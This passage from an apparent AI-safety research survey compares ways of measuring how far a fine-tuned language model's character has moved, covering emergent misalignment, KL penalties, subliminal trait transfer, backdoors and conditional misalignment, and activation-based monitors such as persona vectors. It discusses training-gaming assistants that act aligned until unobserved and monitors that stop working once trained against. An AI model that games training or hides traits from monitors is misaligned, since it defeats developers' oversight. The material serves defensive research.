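This doesn't yet show that KL divergence fails to reflect the difference in character, because the divergence depends on the prompt as well as the reply. Suppose GPT-4o originally gave insecure code in response to one in 1,000 ordinary requests and half of the requests for a teaching example. Training it to do so every time would produce a divergence of at least 6.9 nats on the ordinary requests and 0.7 nats on the requests for a teaching example. The run that changed the model's character could therefore also have had the larger divergence. Showing that KL divergence doesn't reflect the change would require two models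 with different characters but equal divergences from GPT-4o, and misalignment rates alone can't establish that the divergences are equal.

The rates do imply a minimum divergence on the questions used to measure them. If GPT-4o originally gave misaligned answers one time in 10,000, raising that rate to 6% requires an average divergence of at least 0.33 nats per answer, and raising it to 20% requires at least 1.34. Both are less than the 1.61 nats for raising the polite reply from 1% to 50%, and both are measured from the original GPT-4o, which was already an assistant rather than a base model.

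The contrast between the two datasets is also less reliable in smaller models. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on both and sampled 400 answers from each model. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%, so the educational version if anything produced more misalignment. A finer measurement found a small effect in the original direction. Nadaf calculated how the first training step would change the log-probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. For 69% of the prompt groups, the step on insecure code favoured the misaligned answer more than the step on educational code did, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect that both steps shared.

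Other training data produces misalignment more often at this scale. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that two models with the same misalignment rate may be misaligned in entirely different ways, and proposes measuring eight kinds of behaviour separately. KL divergence is also a single number, so it can hide the same differences.

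### Are the directions that change character flat?

Imagine a way of adjusting a network's parameters that changed its character but barely changed its predictions on ordinary text. A KL penalty would hardly resist such an adjustment, and a measured divergence would hardly register it. Nadaf searched for flat directions of this kind in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

1. Other researchers had published three versions of the model, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, that were broadly misaligned. Nadaf extracted the eight main directions in which their training had changed the parameters.
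2. Nadaf moved the original model along each direction by five different amounts, and at each point calculated the average KL divergence of the original's next-token predictions from the moved model's, over 64 passages of 512 tokens.
3. Nadaf repeated this along eight random directions of the same shape and size.

The divergence has its minimum of zero at the original model and at first grows as a power of the distance moved, ε:

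$$\mathrm{KL}(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{k}.$$

An exponent k of 2 is the ordinary case, in which the curve is a parabola. A larger exponent would mean the direction is flat. With k = 4, for example, moving a tenth as far reduces the divergence 10,000-fold instead of 100-fold, so small movements along the direction produce very little divergence.

| | Directions from misaligned models | Random directions |
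|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 2.001 | 2.002 |
| Total curvature, relative to random | 6.92 | 1 |
| Effective number of directions carrying the curvature, out of 8 | 3.55 | 7.12 |

The fitting procedure returned 4.00 on an artificial curve with an exponent of 4, so it could have detected flatness. The number in the last row is low because a few of the eight directions were especially steep, not because any had gone flat. Even the flattest had about three times the curvature of the flattest random direction.

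This is good evidence against the claim that KL divergence doesn't reflect changes in character at all. Changing the parameters along these directions alters the model's predictions more than a random change of the same size does. If the factor of 6.92 is accurate, a limit on KL divergence would let the model move only 38% as far along these directions as along random ones. The order of the two models in the divergence doesn't matter here, since both orders give the same parabola for very small changes.

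The factor of seven is less certain than the exponent because Nadaf approximates curvature by the squared gradient of the divergence. At a given small distance from the minimum of a parabola, the gradient is proportional to the curvature, so squaring it exaggerates the differences in curvature between directions. The true ratio may well be smaller than seven, though still above one.

### Curvature is not the price of a new goal

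Nadaf's measurement gives KL divergence per unit of parameter change, whereas the cost of changing a character is KL divergence per unit of character change. Write h for the curvature and suppose that moving a distance ε changes some goal by an amount g = sε. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,h\,\varepsilon^2=\frac{h}{2s^2}\,g^2.$$

The divergence needed for a given change of goal depends on s, the effect of each unit of parameter change on the goal, which nobody has measured here. If one direction has seven times the curvature of another but changes the goal ten times as much for the same movement, the first needs only 7% as much divergence to produce the same change of goal. Random directions are also an odd benchmark, because they presumably hardly change goals. It would be more informative to compare directions that change a model's goals with directions that change its style or teach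 it chemistry.

The high curvature may not be specific to misalignment. Fine-tuning of any kind probably favours parameter changes with a large effect on predictions, since those reduce the training loss fastest. Nadaf didn't extract directions from harmless fine-tuning for comparison, and lists this among the missing controls.

In another experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned a model on bad advice while preventing its parameters from changing along the eight directions. This restriction lowered the model's rate of misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The character could evidently change through movement along other directions, so we can't use the curvature along these eight to determine the minimum divergence that the change requires.

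Nadaf had much more success with the network's internal activity. The same response produces different activity depending on whether the prompt describes its author as reckless or cautious, and Nadaf extracted those differences from the original model. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This suggests that fine-tuning drew on something already in the model. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have taken away the ability to write as any bad character. Nadaf did not measure how much these differences in activity overlap with the eight parameter directions, so treating them as the same structure is an interpretation.

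These results all come from one 14-billion-parameter model and one fine-tuning method. The model had already been trained as an assistant, so the results don't show whether the structure came from pretraining or from the assistant training. Nadaf considers repeating the extraction on a base model the most valuable remaining measurement.

### A KL penalty on the training data

If changes of character show up in KL divergence, penalising that divergence should help prevent them. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. They added a penalty to the ordinary supervised loss, equal to 0.1 times the KL divergence from the original assistant, and calculated the divergence on the fine-tuning data.

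They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 subtly harmful answers in each of four fields. Then they tested it on Betley's eight questions in three formats, and separately on questions from the field it had trained on:

| Training data | Misaligned on general questions, no penalty | With penalty | Misaligned in the trained field, no penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
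| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment in every case. In a 32-billion-parameter model, it removed at least 85%. The penalty never compared the two models on the general questions, so its benefit must have carried over from the training data through the network's shared parameters.

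The penalty also reduced what the model learned from the data by between a third and three fifths. That would be useful against an attacker, but it would also hinder a customer with a legitimate reason for teaching the model something unusual. A weaker penalty sometimes gave a better trade-off. With λ = 0.03, broad misalignment after training on code fell from 4.0% to 0.5%, while the model wrote insecure code almost as often as before. After medical training, the same λ only halved broad misalignment. With λ = 0.3, broad misalignment disappeared, but harmful medical answers also fell to 7%, so the model had learned very little.

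### What the penalty costs on harmless tasks

Kaczér and colleagues also trained on harmless tasks, including one that changed the meaning of the arithmetic signs, so that "4 + 2" might equal 8. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions, while fine-tuning with the KL penalty reached 0% or 1%. Swapping plus and times has no bearing on a model's values, but it requires answers to which the original model gives almost no probability, and this makes the KL divergence large.

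The size of that failure surprises me. If the loss and the divergence are averages over the same tokens, λ = 0.1 is a mild penalty. Even when the original model gives the right token a one-in-a-million chance, the best trade-off raises its probability to 69% or 91%, depending on the order of the two models in the divergence. An answer needs several such tokens, so I would expect some loss of accuracy, but not a score near zero. Perhaps training ended far from the optimum, or the code weighted the two terms differently from the formula. Either way, λ = 0.1 may not give the same protection in another training pipeline.

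On more realistic tasks, the penalty hindered learning little or not at all. Accuracy on questions in Faroese, which the original model always got wrong, was 45% with the penalty and 42% without it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a smaller model improved from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with a coefficient of 0.1. But with a coefficient of 1.0, it fell to 61%.

The best method overall in the study was to mix in ordinary instruction data equal to 5% of the training set. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples to which a misaligned model assigned much lower probability than an aligned one did, and left out refusals. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this cut broad misalignment by about 94% without reducing learning in the trained field, although the model gave more incoherent answers than with the KL penalty. Like KL divergence, the selection rule uses differences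 in log-probability, but it compares an aligned model with a misaligned one. The KL penalty compares the model with its starting point, so it discourages harmless changes as well as harmful ones.

The tables in *In-Training Defenses* list misalignment, coherence and accuracy, but not the KL divergences the models reached. We therefore know that a stronger penalty led to less misalignment, but not how many nats separated a model that stayed aligned from one that didn't. Most results come from single runs. The protection also may not last. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which a model whose misalignment had been kept narrow by a KL penalty became broadly misaligned after a little more training without the penalty.

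### A KL penalty on separate prompts

A developer can also penalise divergence only on prompts outside the training data. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and penalised its divergence from the original assistant on about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. This let the model change its medical answers as long as it responded to the other prompts as before.

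*Selective Generalization* compared this with six other methods, at various strengths. Adding the 300 examples to the training data slightly reduced alignment on general questions. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The KL penalty and a method that trains on pairs of good and bad answers offered the best compromises, though neither eliminated the trade-off. The paper plots alignment against task performance and gives no divergences in nats.

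One reader was surprised that using the examples for a KL penalty and adding them to the training data had such different effects, since the two should act much alike when the examples are the model's own answers. The penalty may constrain the model far more tightly with the same 300 examples because it compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary at each position, while an added example only shows the model which token came next. The examples also may not have been the model's own answers, in which case training on them would have moved the model.

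The second experiment involved sycophancy, meaning agreeing with a user who is wrong. Azarbal and colleagues trained the small model Gemma-2b-it to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. The model got better at mathematics, but it also began to confirm wrong answers, including some about capital cities and medicine, even when it could give the right ones. To prevent this, the team used examples of an assistant correcting mistakes about capital cities. The KL penalty was promising again, but a method that removes the part of each update that conflicts with those examples did better. Results varied a lot across six training runs.

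The choice of prompts also mattered here. Corrections about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that subject, but examples from more distant subjects did not. A penalty on separate prompts seems to preserve the model's character mainly on subjects close to those prompts.

### Traits that pass through numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from training text that doesn't appear to be about that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the set-up. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers. The student sometimes acquires the obsession, and can answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Misaligned teachers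 can pass on misalignment in the same way.

It may look as if a character has changed with no divergence in the text, but that isn't possible here. If the teacher wrote exactly the same distribution of numbers with and without its obsession, the numbers would carry no information about it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, make this precise. For each sequence r from a teacher told to love owls, they take the difference

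$$G(r)=\log P_{\text{owl}}(r)-\log P_{\text{neutral}}(r),$$

where both probabilities come from the teacher, once with the instruction about owls and once with a neutral one. Averaged over the sequences that the owl-loving teacher writes, this is by definition KL(P_owl‖P_neutral). (They use several neutral instructions and average over those too.) The sequences from biased teachers did have larger average differences than sequences from neutral ones.

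A tiny divergence per sequence can add up to strong evidence over thousands of sequences, even though a human reader would see only numbers. The same is true of the demonstrations that were only 1% likelier under one character than under another.

When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on numbers generated by an owl-loving copy of itself, it named owls as its favourite 30.7% of the time on average, up from 1.1%, though runs varied widely. That change implies an average KL divergence from the original model of at least 0.78 nats on the questions about animals. Numbers from a malicious copy raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to about 30%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the malicious numbers had almost no effect, and numbers generated by one model barely affected a different model. The same kind of text can change the character of one model and not another, so the divergence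 between two sets of training data doesn't determine how the trained model changes.

Liu and colleagues track the student model's change using a weighted sum of its log-probabilities on a fixed set of answers, chosen to show whether the trait is present, rather than its KL divergence from the original model. Penalising only changes in that sum reduced misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. A general KL penalty could match this reduction only by losing about 12 points of accuracy. The trait is detectable in the student's log-probabilities, but penalising the whole divergence also restricts everything else the student is learning.

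Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect in base models. In Pythia-160M, much of the signal was in how often each number appeared. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's sequences, then made new sequences by drawing every number independently at those frequencies. Training on these sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia-160M, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models with a billion parameters. LoRA is a common method that trains a small add-on to the network instead of all its parameters. They also observed transfer without LoRA, which contradicts the title of the earlier paper.

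In another experiment, researchers trained a student on its own continuations of ordinary documents, reducing the KL divergence between its next-token predictions and those of a teacher with a favourite animal. They removed documents and continuations that mentioned the animal, but the student still acquired the preference. Much of it came through the small probabilities the teacher gave to animal words that never appeared in the text. When the researchers left animal names out of the KL calculation, the transfer fell sharply but didn't stop. Although KL divergence was the training loss, the main results report the change in the probability of the animal's name, not how far the finished student had moved from its base model.

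### Characters that appear only in some contexts

A backdoor is a feature of the prompt that brings out behaviour the model otherwise doesn't show. Betley, Cocola and colleagues studied one kind in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). Liu and colleagues cite a later study that found this kind of generalisation brittle across settings. A character that appears only under particular conditions is hard to find, so the brittleness is only partly reassuring.

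Attempts to fix emergent misalignment can accidentally produce a model that is misaligned only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three common methods: mixing harmless data into the harmful data, fine-tuning afterwards on good behaviour, and inoculation prompting, which instructs the model to misbehave during training so that the bad behaviour is weaker evidence about its normal character. All three could appear to work on standard tests, but in certain contexts the models were as broadly misaligned as models trained without these methods. The researchers found those contexts hard to predict.

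On ordinary prompts, a model treated this way could have both a low misalignment rate and a small divergence from the original assistant, so neither measure would reveal the change in character. The tests of KL penalties have the same limitation. Kaczér and colleagues looked for broad misalignment with 24 prompts, and Azarbal and colleagues used the standard questions, so neither result rules out a character that appears only in response to some other cue.

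The choice of prompts for the penalty may matter, because a leftover character might be most likely to appear in contexts that resemble the training. A penalty on the training data at least covers those contexts, while a penalty on 300 unrelated examples deliberately leaves the model free to change in them. One test would be to train a model with each penalty, then measure the divergence and the misalignment rate on prompts that contain possible triggers.

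Nadaf's attempt to remove misalignment by editing parameters is another reason to run such tests. The edit was supposed to delete the structure that carried the bad character from the original model. But when Nadaf artificially injected the character, it took hold at the same strength as in an unedited model, and about 97% of the structure re-formed. A prompt similar to those used in inoculation also made misaligned answers more likely again, though Nadaf tested this at only one strength.

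## Other ways to measure distance between characters

KL divergence can't distinguish an aligned assistant from a training-gaming one on prompts where both write the same text. The pair is therefore a good test for any other measure, which passes if it gives different results for the two before the training-gaming one misbehaves. Researchers have tried comparing networks' internal activity, their answers in chosen situations, their parameters, and the amount of prompting or training it takes to bring a character out.

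### Persona vectors

As a network processes a token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Two characters could write the same sentence with different activations, as Nadaf's reckless and cautious authors did, so a measure based on activations might pass the test.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find the activity that goes with a trait, starting from the trait's name and a short description:

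1. A program generates prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite.
2. The model under study answers them, and the researchers record its activations.
3. They subtract the average activations for responses without the trait from the average for responses with it.

The result is a vector, and the position of the model's activations along it indicates how strongly the trait is present. Researchers can also steer the model by adding the vector to its activations while it writes. When Anthropic steered two small assistants, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with an "evil" vector, the models began to talk about unethical acts. A sycophancy vector made them flatter the user. The vectors therefore help cause the behaviour. Activations also shifted along the evil vector before an evil response began, so a monitor could give some warning.

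A measure tied to a named trait avoids a problem with KL-based model diffing, which mostly found formatting changes. It can also detect things that readers overlook. Anthropic used the vectors to search a large set of real conversations for training examples likely to change a model's personality, and found some that a language model judge had not flagged. Training on the examples that most strongly activated the sycophancy vector produced the most sycophantic model.

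The first step is difficult for a training-gaming character because the method needs responses that visibly show the trait, and this character's responses look like an aligned assistant's. Researchers could extract a vector from a model asked to play a schemer, but that model may not have the same activations as one that is actually scheming. A low reading would therefore be weak evidence that a model isn't scheming, though a high one would still be worth investigating.

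### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They wrote five system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) for each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. The model answered 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. A second model discarded responses in which the first had not taken on the role, and the team averaged the first model's activations over the rest to get a vector for each role.

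Lu and colleagues then looked for the directions along which the role vectors varied most. In Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the main direction ran from characters like ghosts, bards and hermits to characters like reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was near the consultants' end. They define the Assistant Axis as the assistant's average activations minus the average of the role vectors. This axis is close to the main direction.

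Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. After steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years' experience. Stronger steering gave Llama and Gemma a mystical, theatrical style. Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a bad character, which otherwise worked 65% to 89% of the time. A gentler method intervenes only when the activations fall below the assistant's typical level on the axis. It cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

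A similar axis exists in base models. Lu and colleagues ran the role-played responses from Gemma's assistant version through its base model and repeated the analysis. The three main directions in the base model had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those in the assistant version. But both models processed the same text, so this shows that the base model represents the differences between characters, not how likely it is to write as any of them.

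Steering base models gives better evidence. The team took the axis from the assistant versions of Gemma and Llama, applied it to the base models, and had those models complete openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant, the models described more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. Anthropic suggests in its summary of the work that the assistant may inherit properties from such human characters. That fits the persona selection model, but a direction in activation space doesn't measure the character's prior weight.

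The axis probably fails the test, because a training-gaming assistant still acts as an assistant and we should expect to find it at the assistant's end. Distance along the axis is also a poor measure of values. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The user's latest message alone predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, so much of the movement reflects the topic of conversation. Lu and colleagues add that some aspects of the assistant are probably in the weights without appearing explicitly in the activations. A goal that matters only in rare situations could easily be one of them.

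### Does activation distance predict behaviour?

Activation distance and KL divergence partly measure the same thing. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarise 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. To estimate each character's KL divergence from the assistant, G. averaged the log-ratio of the probabilities that the character and the assistant assigned to the character's summaries. In the best layer, these estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with activation distance from the assistant, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

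Distances between two characters other than the assistant seem less meaningful. G. also asked the model, as it played each character, whether it had written each summary. Activation distance predicted the assistant's answers well, with a correlation of −0.88, but for the other characters the correlation averaged only −0.26, and for a few it was positive.

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) tested whether characters with closer activations behave more alike. They gave three small assistants about 2,000 characters to play and compared the characters' answers to 150 questions about what they would do or choose. Then they picked sets of three in which the first character behaved much like the second and very unlike the third, and checked whether activation distance placed the second closer to the first. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Straight-line distance was right 61% to 62%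 of the time, and the best of seven measures, which follows a path through neighbouring characters and gives more weight to unusual kinds of variation, was right 66% to 68%.

These comparisons were easy because the dissimilar character's behaviour was always at least three times as far away. A measure that gets a third of them wrong is unlikely to distinguish two assistants whose behaviour differs only when they think no one is checking.

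### How the geometry moves under narrow fine-tuning

A study posted on an AI safety forum in 2026 examined how this geometry changes in emergent misalignment. The researchers extracted vectors for 48 to 200 roles from several assistants, before and after narrow fine-tuning made the models broadly misaligned. Nearly all the roles moved in much the same direction. However, a fine-tuned model that stayed aligned showed the same kind of common movement, so the movement itself isn't a sign of misalignment.

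The assistant's movement relative to the other roles was more informative. If a typical role moves two units away from the assistant's end of the original axis and the assistant moves five, the assistant's extra movement is three units. Within each model family, the misalignment rate rose with this extra movement. Each family had only three to five fine-tuned versions, and only the Qwen family had enough for a meaningful significance test. Steering against the common movement also reduced misalignment in the Qwen models, but it failed in Llama.

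This is a promising way to look for changes in the assistant without knowing in advance what they are. But the models in the study were openly misaligned, and nobody has shown that a well-behaved model with a different motive would produce the same extra movement.

### Questionnaires and judged scenarios

Another approach is to score a model's answers to questions about itself, or its behavior in particular situations. The distance between two characters is then the difference between their scores. Researchers don't need access to the network, and the scores are much easier to interpret than a KL divergence in nats.

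One 2026 project was based on the five traits psychologists commonly use to describe people: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers trained ten LoRA add-ons for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one to raise and one to lower each trait. They measured the results with a multiple-choice questionnaire and a language model that judged the text. Every add-on changed its own trait more than the other four. But a control add-on, whose instructions were to leave all five traits alone, made the model apologise for things it had got right, nearly as often as the add-on for agreeableness did.

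Human traits may not be the best ones to measure. The same team had the model answer 72 either-or questions after each of 2,500 conversations and looked for groups of answers that varied together. They found four groups, which they named tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution.

Self-description is also a weak guide to behaviour. In Personascope (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues score a character on 30 items, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. One overall score measures how fully the model adopts an identity, and another how far its behaviour moves towards harm. They turned GPT-4.1 into Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, in four ways, and each version said it was Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version made with examples in the prompt refused to help, while the version made by ordinary fine-tuning suggested finding something compromising in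 the journalists' past. A model could adopt a benign character, Marie Curie, just as fully with almost no movement towards harm.

None of the configurations Berczi and colleagues tested combined a large movement towards harm with a weak adopted identity. This isn't evidence that such characters don't exist, because they mostly tested characters that someone had deliberately and openly induced. A training-gaming assistant would claim no unusual identity and might still do harm in the right circumstances.

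The scores also depend on wording. Replacing leading questions with open ones lowered the score on one item from 0.80 to zero and on another from 0.94 to 0.55. A questionnaire can barely distinguish the aligned character from the training-gaming one, because both know which answers their developers want. A judged scenario can distinguish them only if the training-gaming character believes the situation is real.

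### The same character in an agent task

Even an honest character can score differently in a different setting. Another 2026 forum study used three small models that earlier researchers had trained to have characters such as sarcastic, poetic or sycophantic. A classifier that tried to identify the character from a sample of text scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on chat replies, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.09. The same models then used software tools to carry out tasks that ended with sending an email. On the text of those emails, the classifier scored only 0.29 to 0.55.

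The classifier was trained on chat replies, so part of the drop may come from the classifier doing worse on unfamiliar text. One reader suggested that the models may also suppress their character when writing emails, as many people do. Either way, a distance measured in chat is poor evidence about a model working as an agent.

For agents, it makes more sense to compare whole sequences of actions, but running every model on every task takes a lot of compute. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) instead places agents on a map without running them, using a common set of reference runs. Across 28 pairs of models doing simulated household tasks, distances on one such map had a correlation of 0.86 with the KL divergence between the models' actual runs. But the distances were too large, typically by a factor of 7.5 in one version of the method and 74 in another, so they are useful for ranking pairs of agents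 but not for estimating the divergence in nats. They also share KL divergence's weakness, since two characters that would act alike in all the reference runs would be at the same spot on the map.

### Distance in weights

The simplest distance between two fine-tuned versions of a network is the distance between their parameters. One can list the change in every parameter as one long vector and take its length, or compare the directions of two such vectors. These directions can carry information about character. In the project on personality traits, the add-on that raised a trait always pointed away from the one that lowered it. Multiplying an add-on by a negative number reversed its effect, and adding two add-ons roughly combined their effects.

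The length of the vector is much less informative. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the parameters but none of the outputs. In Nadaf's curvature test, moving the same distance changed a model's predictions much more in some directions than in others.

An aligned assistant and a training-gaming one would almost certainly have different weights, but so would two aligned assistants from different training runs. Distance in weights therefore passes the test only trivially. To interpret the difference, a researcher would need to know which direction in weight space corresponds to training-gaming, and finding that direction requires models already known to game training. This is unfortunate because distance in weights is probably the closest of these measures to Carlsmith's idea of nearness between goals.

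### How much it takes to bring a character out

Distance can also be measured by the number of examples needed in the prompt to produce a character. A character that appears after one example is in some sense closer than one that takes a hundred. Unlike the other measures, this one is directly related to prior weight. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of a character are its prior log odds plus the evidence in the prompt, so a rarer character needs more evidence.

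Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this into a formula. If a prompt contains N examples of a character's answers, and the researchers steer the activations towards the character with strength m, the log odds of the character are

$$b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}+a\,m.$$

Here b is the prior log odds, γ measures how much evidence the examples supply, and a measures the effect of steering. The exponent contains α because each new example adds less than the one before. The character becomes more likely than not when the total passes zero, which takes

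$$N^*=\left(\frac{-(b+a\,m)}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

examples. Take γ = 1 and α = 0.5 for illustration, with no steering. A character with prior odds of 1 to 100 then needs about 21 examples, and one with odds of 1 to 10,000 needs about 85. Steering that multiplies the odds by ten brings the first figure down to about 5.

For a rare character, −b is almost the same as log(1/w), the largest KL divergence that selecting a character of prior weight w can produce. Counting examples is therefore an indirect way to estimate that limit, but the count isn't proportional to it. In this illustration, doubling −b quadruples the number of examples.

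Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five characters, including a narcissist and a moral nihilist. Each example was a yes-or-no answer to whether the model would say a given statement. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. This is an impressive result, but a pattern of yes-or-no answers is much less than a character. The model had already been trained as an assistant, so b describes the odds after that training. Fitting the formula to both a base model and its fine-tuned version would show how much training had changed the odds. Wolf and colleagues made a related estimate for LLaMA models, using the rate at which a prompted model converges on bad behaviour to predict how long a harmful prompt must be.

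How hard it is to induce a character also depends on the method and the model. Berczi and colleagues found that a two-sentence system prompt made GPT-4.1 take on the character of Voldemort at least as deeply as fine-tuning did. A reader doubted this, citing earlier work in which prompted and fine-tuned models differed a lot on adversarial prompts. The same kind of system prompt scored 0.96 for depth on Llama-3.3-70B but 0.35 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's training makes Claude resist such prompts. If so, the difficulty of inducing a character may reflect that resistance rather than the character's rarity.

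Wording matters for training data as well. The personality project also tried its method on a model trained only on text from before 1930. The training failed until the researchers rewrote the trait descriptions in the language of the period, and even then only some of the add-ons worked. Writers of the 1920s presumably knew these traits but would have described them differently.

In the formula, γ is zero for examples that the aligned and training-gaming characters would write equally often, because they give no evidence of which character is writing. No number of them will bring out the training-gaming character. Examples of open scheming would work, but the number needed would then measure how readily the model can play a schemer, which an entirely aligned assistant might do well if a novelist asked.

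### Which of these could training use?

| Measure | Needs | Detects | Misses | Use as a training penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Both models' token probabilities | Any change in text on the chosen prompts | Different motives behind the same text | Common |
| Persona vectors | Activations, and responses that show the trait | Named traits, sometimes before the response | Traits that nobody named or that the model hides | Possible, though steering during training is the tested method |
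| Assistant Axis | Activations from many role-played responses | Drift away from the assistant | Bad characters that act as the assistant | Possible, though researchers have mainly limited activations after training |
| Questionnaires and judged scenarios | Responses and a judge | Changed values in the situations tested | Characters that recognise the test | Possible as a reward, but it teaches the model to pass |
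| Distance in weights | Both sets of parameters | That something changed | What changed | Easy, but it also restricts harmless learning |
| Cost of bringing a character out | Examples of the character and many trials | How readily a model plays it | Whether the usual assistant is that character | Too slow to repeat at every step |

Persona vectors are the most promising alternative for training, because they single out one trait and leave the model free to change in other ways. Anthropic's researchers add the unwanted trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning on harmful data, rather than penalising the trait, so the model can fit the data without acquiring it. They stop adding the vector after training. This kept the models' behaviour good with little or no loss on a test of general knowledge, whereas steering against the trait after training made the models less capable.

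A penalty on the vector would be riskier because the network could satisfy it by representing the trait in some other way, and the vector would then also stop working as a monitor. Similarly, Nadaf found that blocking eight directions in parameter space did little to prevent misalignment. A developer who wants to use one of these measures to check the finished model therefore has a good reason not to train against it.
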